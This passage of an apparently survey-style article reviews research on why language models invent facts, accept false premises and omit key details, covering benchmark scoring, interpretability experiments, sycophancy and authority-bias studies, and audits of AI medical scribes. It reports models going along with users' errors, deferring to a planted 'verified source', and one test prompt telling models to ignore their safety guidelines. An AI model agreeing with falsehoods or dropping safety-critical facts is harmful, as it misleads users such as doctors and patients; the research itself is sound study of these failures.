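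If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. More generally, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold in the instructions for each question.

| Confidence needed to answer | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence | Score for abstaining |
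|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Above 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Above 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Above 90% | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. Such grading can hide a large difference in error rates. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul* reports OpenAI's figures for one test, on which a GPT-5 model abstained on 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, with 24% correct against 22%, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

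Newer models also differ widely in how readily they guess. The blog Live in the Future reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. The rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were 50% and 36%. Since GPT-5.5's two figures add up to more than 100%, the 86% must be a share of the questions it did not get right. On that reading, it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. The blog divides 86 by 57 and concludes that the model gives 1.5 wrong answers for every right one, but the correct figure would be about 0.65.

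These differences fit the view that models can learn to guess less. They don't show that benchmark scoring causes the guessing, because the companies train their models in many different ways. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train on a similar reward or use the benchmark's scores to choose between versions.

### How a model registers that it doesn't know

To decline only the questions it can't answer, a model needs some internal signal of what it knows. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. To find the signal, they then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large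 number of simpler features, many of which people can interpret.

Some features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature. The same happened with the film *12 Angry Men* and the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

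The researchers then changed these features while the smallest Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Increasing the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time. Altering its weights so it could no longer represent this feature made refusals much rarer. Increasing the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictional player it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-entity feature also made later parts of the model attend less to the entity's name, where they normally pick up facts about it. Effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama were similar but weaker.

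Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when a user asks a question. If the model recognises the subject, "known answer" features suppress them, and the model replies. For example, it answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it says that it cannot find a record of him.

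Interventions mostly supported this explanation. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, Claude sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can also explain an error that the researchers did not induce. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave a famous one that he did not write. Karpathy's name weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. So the model seems to have recognised the name and answered without having learned which papers Karpathy wrote. This suggests that invention may be especially likely for subjects that a model recognises but has learned little about, since its default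 is to decline when a subject is completely unfamiliar.

But these features can't be the whole mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Ferrando and colleagues also needed large changes, about twice the overall size of the model's activations at that point.

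### When the right fact was available

If missing knowledge were the only cause, a model would rarely invent something when the correct fact was in its training data. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) checked this for a sample of errors. Its benchmark of 10,923 prompts across nine tasks produced about 150,000 responses from 14 models. The paper labelled an error Type A if the correct fact was in the training data, Type B if the data contained the error itself or a fact that the model took out of context, and Type C if the data contained none of these.

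The type of error depended on the task. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the correct college was usually in the training data (Type A). When they imported non-existent software packages, between 38% and 72% of the invented names appeared in that data (Type B). Some of these names were modules in private projects, and others came from a different programming language.

Summaries give the clearest evidence that missing knowledge does not explain all invented content. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements by the better models and found that 83 came from misreading the source document and 17 from adding outside information. In the misreading cases, the source contained the right information, but the model still got a name or a relationship wrong.

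The tracing has two limits. Only OLMo's training data was public, so for the other models the researchers searched public collections of web text that the models may have learned from. They also recorded whether a fact was present but not how often. Kalai and colleagues expect a model to learn a fact poorly if it appears only once or twice, as a senator's college might, so a Type A error does not contradict their account. HALOGEN also mixes two of the failures discussed here. One task asks for details of a famous meeting between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Nietzsche and James Watt. A model that describes the meeting has accepted a false premise and then invented the details.

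Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested more directly whether models fail to use facts they have learned. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist each description meant. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. On 2,925 questions, models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of the cases where a model chose wrongly, it had answered the separate questions correctly.

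Hu and colleagues think that a strong association can override the decisive detail in a prompt. Asked which of two physicists "did not formulate" special relativity, a model may pick Einstein because its training text so often links him with the theory. They also prove that this can happen, but only by assuming that the prompt's wording doesn't change how the model weighs the two names. That is close to assuming the conclusion, so their experiments are better evidence. The experiments show that a model can answer wrongly even about a fact it has learned, although choosing the wrong one of two names is a milder failure than inventing a name.

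### Does training for reasoning increase invention?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and is rewarded for good ones. The reward is commonly 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong guess. Training itself then uses the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

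Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared models with and without reasoning training in six groups, and found that the reasoning-trained models had higher error rates on three benchmarks. They add that this reward could also cause trouble because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question is never rewarded on that question, so training doesn't push it towards a different answer. When they examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and its reasoning counterpart R1 got wrong, most of the errors came from faulty reasoning steps.

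The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it first appears, because in four of the six groups the reasoning model was trained to imitate R1's written reasoning and did not go through the reinforcement learning itself. HaluEval, one of the benchmarks, asks a model to pick the correct answer from two, so a mistake there is a misjudgement rather than invented content.

Other results conflict. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models hallucinated less after supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, but more after either one alone. Li and Ng found more hallucination after reinforcement learning even when supervised training came first. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* reports how often four models included fabricated or inaccurate information when they analysed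 the causes of safety incidents. Two reasoning models had the highest and lowest rates, 61% of cases for OpenAI's o3 and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, was 32%.

Reasoning also removes some errors. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while R1 spelled the word out and got it right. The important factor may be how training treats uncertainty. *REIN* (2026) rewards a reasoning model for abstaining when none of its sampled attempts is correct, and also trains it to review its reasoning. The paper reports 58–72% fewer wrong answers that the model endorses, but it can't show how much the reward contributed because both changes were made together.

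### What this predicts for false premises and omissions

Missing knowledge probably explains some cases of premise acceptance too. If it explained all of them, models would accept false assumptions mostly about obscure subjects, where they lack the knowledge to detect the error. Missing knowledge does not explain correction suppression, as in the Tesla example, where the model had the same knowledge both times and did not need to guess.

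Even when a model doesn't know the answer, adopting a user's answer seems to differ from inventing one. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate unaided. When the user suggested no answer, Claude appeared to make up a number. When the user suggested one, it worked backwards to find an intermediate step that would lead to that answer. This is a single example, but in it the user's claim shaped the computation, which a theory based on rare facts does not cover.

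Invented content and accepted false premises may still be connected, because the "can't answer" features are also active when Claude questions a user's premise. If recognising a subject suppresses these features in both situations, models should be more likely to accept a false assumption about a famous subject. Neither set of experiments on these features tested this.

The statistical account explains even less about omission. In the metformin example, the patient's kidney function is in the record, so it makes no difference how often such facts appeared in training. The formal definition also counts a response as an error only if it contains a falsehood, so the answer that never mentions the kidneys would count as valid. Kalai and colleagues even list leaving out details among the ways a model can express uncertainty. Their proposed remedy for invention, a penalty for wrong answers, could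 make omissions more common because it encourages models to drop low-confidence claims, including some that the reader needs.

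## Why do models accept a false premise they could have corrected?

Listeners normally accept what a speaker takes for granted. When a colleague says that she has to take her dog to the vet, a listener who didn't know she had a dog now assumes that she does. Linguists call this accommodation. It saves time and rarely does harm, because most presuppositions are true. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, add that accommodation depends on plausibility, so a listener is more likely to object if the colleague says "penguin" instead of "dog". They also review research suggesting that people process presuppositions faster and less deeply than direct statements, which would help explain why so many people miss the mistake about Moses and the ark.

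Objecting to a false premise can also embarrass the person who holds it. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter asking Mary how old the king of France is, when Mary knows that France has no king. She can say "wait a minute", which embarrasses him, or "65", which leads him to conclude that she believes in the king too. People often avoid contradicting each other for this reason, and they are even polite in this way to robots. But models don't simply copy human habits. The paper cites a comparison in which language models were 77.5% less likely than people to work to establish shared understanding, for example by asking a follow-up question.

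Leaving a false premise uncorrected is sometimes reasonable. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FPCO-Dialog*, asked 20 models about pictures while repeatedly misdescribing something in them. When a question called a train "the bus on the tracks" and asked whether it was at a station, GPT-5.4 replied that it seemed to be at a platform, which is probably what the user wanted to know. On average, the models corrected about 56% of errors about what an object was, but only 15% of errors about where it was. Ma and colleagues point out that a model may have let an error pass as harmless or may never have noticed it. A model can also correct an error and still answer the question, as Qwen3.6-Plus did when it pointed out that a "cat" was a dog and answered the question about its mouth.

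### Plausible falsehoods are harder to reject

The two studies by the German researchers form a benchmark called FLEX. For one, Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 questions in German, each falsely presupposing that a politician had done something at another party's conference. They varied the word that carried the presupposition, the type of sentence, the parties and the plausibility of the activity. Human annotators judged that GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition 84% of the time, Llama 3 8B 16% and Mistral 7B 2%.

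The plausibility of the falsehood had the most consistent effect. GPT-4o accepted 18% of falsehoods about ordinary activities, such as giving a speech, but only 2% of those about unlikely ones, such as karaoke. It also rejected fewer falsehoods when the parties were politically close (70% for the centre-left SPD and the Left party) than when they were far apart (91% for the Left party and the far-right AfD). Wording the sentence as a plain question, as a negation or with "possibly" made no significant difference for GPT-4o, but it did for Llama.

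Despite the paper's title, the study did not vary the stakes. Every question was about politics, so the results can't show whether models take more care when an error would do more harm. The study also had no human comparison group, and the researchers assumed that people would reject such blatant falsehoods.

The effect of plausibility looks like human accommodation, but ignorance could produce it too. A model that doesn't know whether a politician spoke at a rival's conference can only judge how likely it sounds. Lachenmaier and colleagues therefore took party positions from an official German voting guide and asked about each one both directly, to test whether the model knew it, and with a loaded question that presupposed the opposite position. In one example, Llama replied that many voters were angry about the AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, although the AfD supports such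 controls.

### The same premise, alone and inside a task

The largest test of this kind is Chen and colleagues' study of correction suppression, the source of the Tesla example. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 300 false premises, and the researchers reviewed each one. They gave eight models each premise alone and then in up to ten versions of a routine task. The suppression rate is the share of premises that a model corrected when given alone but accepted in a task.

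| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected in a task | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

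A premise counted as suppressed if the model fully accepted it in any of the ten versions, so the 10.0% for GPT-5.1 is the share of premises that it didn't fully accept in any version, not the share of requests in which it corrects the premise. Another experiment in the paper seems to have used a single version of the task for each premise. In that experiment, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30% of the premises, compared with 0.7% when they were presented alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4% and DeepSeek-V3.2 60%. The effect is still large for most of the models, but the risk in a typical request is much lower than the suppression rates suggest.

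### Were the models only following instructions?

The tasks discouraged extra comments with phrases such as "no disclaimers needed", so the models may have left the premise uncorrected because the user told them not to comment. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding one element of the task at a time to the bare premise and measuring how much more often six models fully accepted it.

| Added to the premise | Average increase in full acceptance (percentage points) |
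|---|---|
| Background about the user | 0.4 |
| Request for brevity | 2.2 |
| Output format | 3.3 |
| Writing style | 6.1 |
| Length limit | 8.9 |
| Instruction discouraging comments | 10.1 |
| Everything together | 32.6 |

The instruction has the largest effect of any single element, and Chen and colleagues call it the main driver. But on its own it produces less than a third of the full increase, only slightly more than a length limit does. The experiment didn't test all the other elements together without the instruction, so it doesn't show how much suppression would remain.

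When the prompt added that there was "no need to verify the basics", acceptance of false premises rose from 29% to 84% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 18% to 61% for GPT-5.1. The sample prompts also differ in other ways, such as the user's supposed profession, so the wording may not explain the whole rise. An openly manipulative prompt, which told the model to ignore its safety guidelines and not to question the premise, worked less well than a polite request for publication-ready text. GPT-5.1 accepted 38% of the premises with the manipulative prompt and 87% with the polite one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the manipulative wording triggered the model's training to refuse.

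Lack of space explains little of the effect. With comments discouraged throughout, Gemini accepted 29% of the false premises under a 50-word limit and about 40% under a 3,000-word limit, but 15% with no limit. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 18%, 12% and 11%, so lack of space may have contributed there.

The objection therefore has some force, especially where the user asks the model not to check. But an instruction to leave out comments doesn't require the model to repeat an error. The model could have obeyed every part of the request by writing, in formal prose and without comment, that the Model S reached customers in 2012. Such a silent correction isn't possible when the event is wholly invented, such as a merger that never took place, because any useful answer has to challenge the question.

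### What happens inside the model

Chen and colleagues then examined Qwen3.5-9B's internal processing of 134 premises that it had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted within a task. They first measured how improbable the model rated the false words as it read them. These ratings were strongly correlated between the two settings (0.96), so the task did not seem to make the model overlook the words.

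The model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each part of the text as it processes another part, did change. In the early layers, attention from the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, to the false claim was only about 0.6 times as strong when the claim was part of a task. In the later layers, it was at least twice as strong. The activations for the two settings differed most in between, from layer 11 to layer 23. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error, but the task diverts its attention at first, and by the time attention returns, the model is already committed to complying.

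The comparison is weak because all the prompts the model corrected were bare premises, and all those it accepted contained a task. Attention and activations would differ between such prompts even if the model had corrected every one. A better comparison would use only task prompts and contrast those the model corrected with those it didn't. A true but unusual phrase can also be improbable, so surprise doesn't prove that the model detected an error either.

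The interventions are better evidence because they changed what the model wrote. Correction Direction Steering is the steering method described in the first section, applied here at layer 11 with a direction calculated from 30 separate pairs of bare and task prompts. Dynamic Payload Amplification needs no example pairs. It finds the words that gain the most attention between the early and late layers, usually the false claim, and strengthens their influence at the last layer. The researchers also tried telling the model to check the user's facts. They checked whether the methods did any damage with questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

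| Method | Corrected, Qwen3.5-9B | Corrected, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro, Qwen | MMLU-Pro, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 38.1% | 78.9% | 20.6% |
| Correction Direction Steering | 58.2% | 53.7% | 61.0% | 34.0% |
| Dynamic Payload Amplification | 32.8% | 50.0% | 86.7% | 28.8% |

Qwen starts at zero because the researchers chose prompts on which it had failed. Its figures also include partial doubts as corrections, while Llama's do not. In a smaller test on 20 prompts, the steering direction led to corrections on 50% and a random direction on 10%, so the effect isn't just the result of disturbing the model.

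Steering lowered Qwen's MMLU-Pro score by almost 17 points, possibly because the direction captures the difference between a bare premise and a task, so adding it may weaken the model's response to task instructions in general. The apparent gain from amplification is also uncertain, because it was measured on 233 questions and the scoring excludes answers that ran past the length limit. Some of the gain could come from a change in which answers were excluded.

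### False premise heads

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) had earlier offered a different explanation in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, based on two Llama 2 models. They selected facts that a model could state when asked directly, such as the year of Einstein's Nobel Prize (1921). They then asked questions that contained a false version of the fact, such as why Einstein received the 1920 prize. On such questions about films, the larger model gave the right fact only 24% of the time. The questions were not part of a larger task, so older models could fail without the pressures that Chen and colleagues studied.

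Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads, the units in each layer that move information from one part of the text to another. They first ran the model on the false-premise question and recorded every head's output. They then replaced the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX" and recorded the outputs again. Finally, they reran the original question, replacing one head's output at a time with its output from the placeholder run. If the replacement changed how strongly the model predicted the correct fact, that head had been passing on the effect of the false detail. A few heads, mostly in the early layers, had a much greater effect than the rest, and the researchers named them "false premise heads".

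Their method for reducing the errors, FAITH, switches these heads off at the position of the false detail. Switching off five heads in the smaller model raised its accuracy on the film questions from 47% to 78%, while switching off random heads gave 46%. Switching off heads that the researchers had found using questions about prizes worked almost as well on the film questions. In the larger model, accuracy rose from 24% to 59%.

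FAITH works only if someone already knows which words are false, and that person could correct the question instead. Yuan and colleagues tested it only on false-premise questions, so their results don't rule out that it also makes a model ignore true details.

Studies also report opposite patterns in the early layers. In Llama 2, these layers drew more on the false detail when the model went on to accept it, but in Qwen3.5-9B they drew less on it. Both results may be right, since the studies used different models and compared different things, but neither gives a general mechanism for why models accept false premises.

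### When the question is about something else

The doctor in the metformin example asks for a new drug and doesn't ask whether the patient has an allergy. A small experiment suggests that the difference matters a great deal. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave Minerva-7B, an Italian model, false versions of 25 facts, each presented in five ways. When they took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, Minerva accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When they stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, Minerva accepted it for only one to four.

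The researchers then examined 25 cases in which Minerva gave the false answer although the correct word was among the leading candidates in its middle layers. When they blocked the direction in its activations that promotes the false word, Minerva gave the correct answer in 11 cases. Blocking a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word, never restored the correct answer. In those 11 cases, then, the correct answer was available, but the false word prevented Minerva from giving it. This result comes from a single small model, but it fits the idea that a model may use a fact it knows when the question is about that fact and fail to use it when the question is about something else.

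### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

A false premise can also come from a document or a search result, and models seem to treat these differently from a user's mistake. *Authority Bias in Language Models* tests this with trivia questions that a model can answer correctly without help. One prompt attributes a wrong answer to a "verified source", and another has the user claim to be an expert and give the same answer. The source overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models, and it influenced most of them more than the user did. Both prompts state the error openly, so the experiment tests deference more than presupposition.

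To find out whether the same internal process was responsible, the researchers identified one direction in the activations for each kind of prompt and removed it. The table shows how the share of wrong answers changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
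| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen and GPT-OSS, removing each direction mainly affected the corresponding kind of prompt. The effects were less distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. In an older OLMo model, the researchers could not separate the effects at all.

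The source and user directions are also almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The paper suggests that they share a large component, which registers that somebody has endorsed an answer, and differ in a small one, which reflects who endorsed it. In line with this, adding a direction derived from the source prompts made GPT-OSS give in to a persistent user in 91% of conversations, up from 39%. Even so, training a model not to give in to its users may not stop it from accepting a bad search result. Other work has found forms of sycophancy that researchers can change separately.

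### How much is missing knowledge?

Sathyanathan and colleagues put the same claims to each reasoning model in five phrasings of increasing strength, from a neutral question about whether the claim was true to a demand for a report confirming it. A model that rejects a false claim when asked neutrally but supports it in a report can't have failed for lack of knowledge. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives a rough estimate of the smallest share of failures at the strongest level that must come from the phrasing.

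| Model, with reasoning on | Not challenged, neutral question | Not challenged, strongest demand | Minimum share due to phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 21% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20% | 45% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 41% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 21% | 37% | 43% |

The true share may be higher, since a model can know something and still answer a neutral question about it incorrectly. But a demand for a report "confirming" a claim could be read as a request for persuasive writing, in which case going along with it is not always a mistake.

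Reasoning helped most when the phrasing was strongest. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on false claims by 1 point for neutral questions and 13 points for the strongest demands, and GPT-5 Mini's by 0 and 9 points. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps these models use what they already know, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did not show the pattern, and Qwen 3 8B also became less accurate about true claims. In 57% of the 240 failures that the researchers read, the model supported the false claim even after expressing uncertainty in its reasoning.

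Missing knowledge explains a much smaller share of failures in the study of correction suppression. GPT-5.1 failed to correct 11 of the 300 premises when they were presented alone and another 259 when they were part of a task, so ignorance could account for only about 4% of its failures. For Gemini 3 Flash, the weakest model on premises presented alone, the figure is 23%. Both figures are probably too low, because giving each model ten chances to fail inflates the number of failures in a task. The grading also counted refusals and statements that the model could not verify the claim as corrections, so some of the apparent knowledge was only doubt.

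Models may be more likely to accept a false premise when their training data leaves room for doubt than when it clearly contradicts the premise. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 68% of premises about product versions that did not exist, but only 28% of premises that credited an achievement to the wrong person. A company could have released a new version after the model's training ended, whereas the author of a famous theory doesn't change.

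For well-known facts, then, models seem to accept most false premises because of how they select a response. Across a wider range of claims, the phrasing accounts for about half of the failures or more when the user pushes hard, and missing knowledge could explain much of the rest. Teaching models more facts would therefore solve only part of the problem. Making them check every premise also has a drawback, because Wang and colleagues find that unreliable checking worsens models' answers to ordinary questions.

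## Why do models leave out what matters?

A model can leave out something important even when the user has made no mistake. This can happen whenever a task requires choosing what to include, and writing up a medical consultation involves many such choices. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to sign. In three audits of AI-written notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

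### How researchers counted them

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real appointments into scripts. A trainee doctor and a researcher playing the patient read each script aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The trainees then looked for errors in the 44 resulting notes, and two reviewers sorted them by type. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

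The other two audits used checklists. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) gave ChatGPT-4 the transcripts of 14 simulated appointments, three times each, and compared the notes with clinical experts' lists of key facts. Omissions made up 86.3% of the errors, additions 10.5% and incorrect facts 3.2%. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played the same 14 appointments to five digital scribes, used the same checklists and found that omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The two results are therefore not independent. Using a checklist probably also raises the share of omissions, because every missing item counts as an error, while an invented detail counts only if a grader notices it.

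Anderson and colleagues judged that 13 errors could cause severe harm or death, and nine of these involved omissions. Two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

A larger audit found a much lower share of omissions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to search the 565 notes for possible errors. Two reviewer models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important candidates, and a third decided when they disagreed. Only 618 survived, of which 23.1% were omissions. The reviewers were told to reject a candidate on any defensible ground, and leaving a detail out of a short note is often defensible. When one reviewer was given a more lenient instruction for a fifth of the notes, it accepted 79.0% of candidates, up from 9.3%.

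The share of errors that are omissions depends heavily on how people count them. The share of notes with an omission may vary less. Fox and colleagues found that 15.4% of notes had at least one, and they cite a study in which doctors reported accidental omissions in 18% of their own AI-drafted notes.

People leave things out too. In their work on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' notes from a public collection with the transcripts and found that 56% of the 1,030 discrepancies were missing facts. Some of those omissions were no doubt sensible, but a high share of omissions is clearly not unique to language models.

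Medical advice shows a similar pattern. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 general models and four clinical search tools on 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and leaving out an action they considered appropriate counted as an error of omission. Across the systems, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error with potential for severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have produced a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

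Wu and colleagues warn that their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. The 80% is best read as a measure of how incomplete the advice would be if a doctor did only what it said.

### Information that never reached the model

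Some omissions happen because the model never received the fact. An AI scribe that only receives audio can't record the strength printed on a box of pills unless somebody reads it out. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also received video, using simulated conversations about patients' medicines. With video, it missed 10 of 2,160 pieces of information and got 36 wrong, so omission was no longer the main problem.

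Faulty speech recognition could also cause omissions, but it seems to explain few of those in the audits. Anderson and colleagues found about 14 errors per transcript, and only about a fifth of them affected the note. Omissions were still the main type of error when ChatGPT-4 worked from professional transcripts, without speech recognition. Most omissions must therefore result from what the model does with facts it has received.

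### Recognising an item without listing it

A model may leave an item out of an answer even when it can correctly judge that the item belongs there. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied correction suppression) tested this with tasks that have a definite right answer. In the simplest, a model saw 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It had to list every word that fitted the rule and, separately, say whether each word fitted, one at a time.

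The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect answer.

| Model | Listing the words | Judging each word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.88 | 0.96 |
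| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Without reasoning, every model was better at judging than at listing. The same was true for numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3", where the Qwen models scored 0.94 to 1.00 at judging but 0.66 to 0.79 at listing.

Chen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The three smaller Qwen models could write the rules as short computer programs that picked out the right words almost perfectly, so a failure to understand the rules does not explain the gap. The output format explained only part of it. When the 14B model had to mark every word as in or out, so that it could not skip a word or stop early, its score rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below its 0.76 for judging.

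A version of Qwen2.5-7B without the training that turns a raw model into an assistant did no better at listing, which suggests that models don't leave things out just because this training teaches them to give short answers. That version wrote 8.5 words on average when fewer than five were correct.

That last result also limits what the experiment shows about omission. A model that lists too many words and still scores badly is adding wrong words as well as missing right ones, and F1 penalises both. The experiment does show a real problem with listing, but the problem isn't limited to omission.

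Chen and colleagues measured omissions more clearly with a harder task, asking models to list every word with a given meaning and comparing the answers with WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. The 3B model listed 23% of the expected words and the 72B model 58%. The 72B model did much better when judging whether a particular word had the meaning, with an F1 of 0.79. The difference is like that between recalling a name and recognising it. Having models generate ten lists and then filter the combined results gave no consistent improvement.

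Reasoning nearly closed the gap on the word rules, probably because it let the models check the words one by one before answering. It is less clear whether this would work when the models aren't given the candidates or a simple rule. In another experiment, models wrote tests meant to accept correct computer programs and reject faulty ones. Qwen's tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not help GPT-5.1, so it doesn't reliably fix every task of this kind. The errors came mostly from wrong expected outputs and invented requirements, which aren't omissions in the sense used here.

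Medical advice is closer to the synonym task. The question "What should I prescribe instead of metformin?" doesn't list the facts to consider, so the model has to bring up kidney function without being asked about it. It might fail to do so even if it would answer correctly when asked whether kidney function matters. Wu and colleagues found some indirect support for this. Prompts that encouraged complete recommendations improved the general models, which suggests that these models could already have produced some of the missing advice. The same prompts made the clinical search tools worse, perhaps because the prompts conflicted with instructions that the companies had built in.

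The gap between recognising and listing is the best-established cause considered here, at least for models that answer without reasoning. It is still unknown how much of the omission in real notes and advice this gap explains.

### Why a second look finds additions more easily

Chen and colleagues used the synonym lists to test whether a model that can recognise a missing item can also fix omissions by reviewing its answer. They gave a model a correct list, a list with two wrong words added, or a list with two correct words removed, and asked it to name any words to delete or add.

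| Reviewer | Planted additions caught | Planted deletions caught | Unsupported words added to each correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The reviewer only has to judge a word already on the page to catch a wrong one, but it has to produce a missing word itself, which is the listing task again. The 72B model recovered more of the missing words, but it also added about five times as many unsupported ones to lists that were already correct. Some of those additions may have been good synonyms that WordNet lacks.

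The 71% overstates the 7B model's performance, because the model also deleted about two correct words from each correct list. It would have caught some of the planted words just by deleting freely.

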